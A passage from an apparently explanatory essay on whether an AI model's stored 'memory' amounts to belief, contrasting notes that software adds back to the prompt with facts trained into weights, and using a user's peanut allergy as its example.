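The sceptic couldn't call the stored fact a mere note if the assistant kept it in its weights. Research on nested learning and test-time training aims at something like this. But Natangelo points out that users of current systems can't change a model's weights during a conversation, and describes most products' "memory" as text stored outside the model that software adds back to the prompt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides fit this description, since they discuss files, lists and summaries.

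Conversations can affect the weights later. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models through ordinary training, unless the user turns this off. This training produces a model that many people share, so it isn't a way for the assistant to remember one user's allergy.

Even if a company updated the weights as a user talked, the result wouldn't necessarily be more like a belief than the note is. Facts added through training are often less well connected to a model's other knowledge than facts in its context window. A separate set of weights for each user would keep her allergy out of other people's conversations, but after her retest she could no longer find the line about peanuts in a list and delete it.
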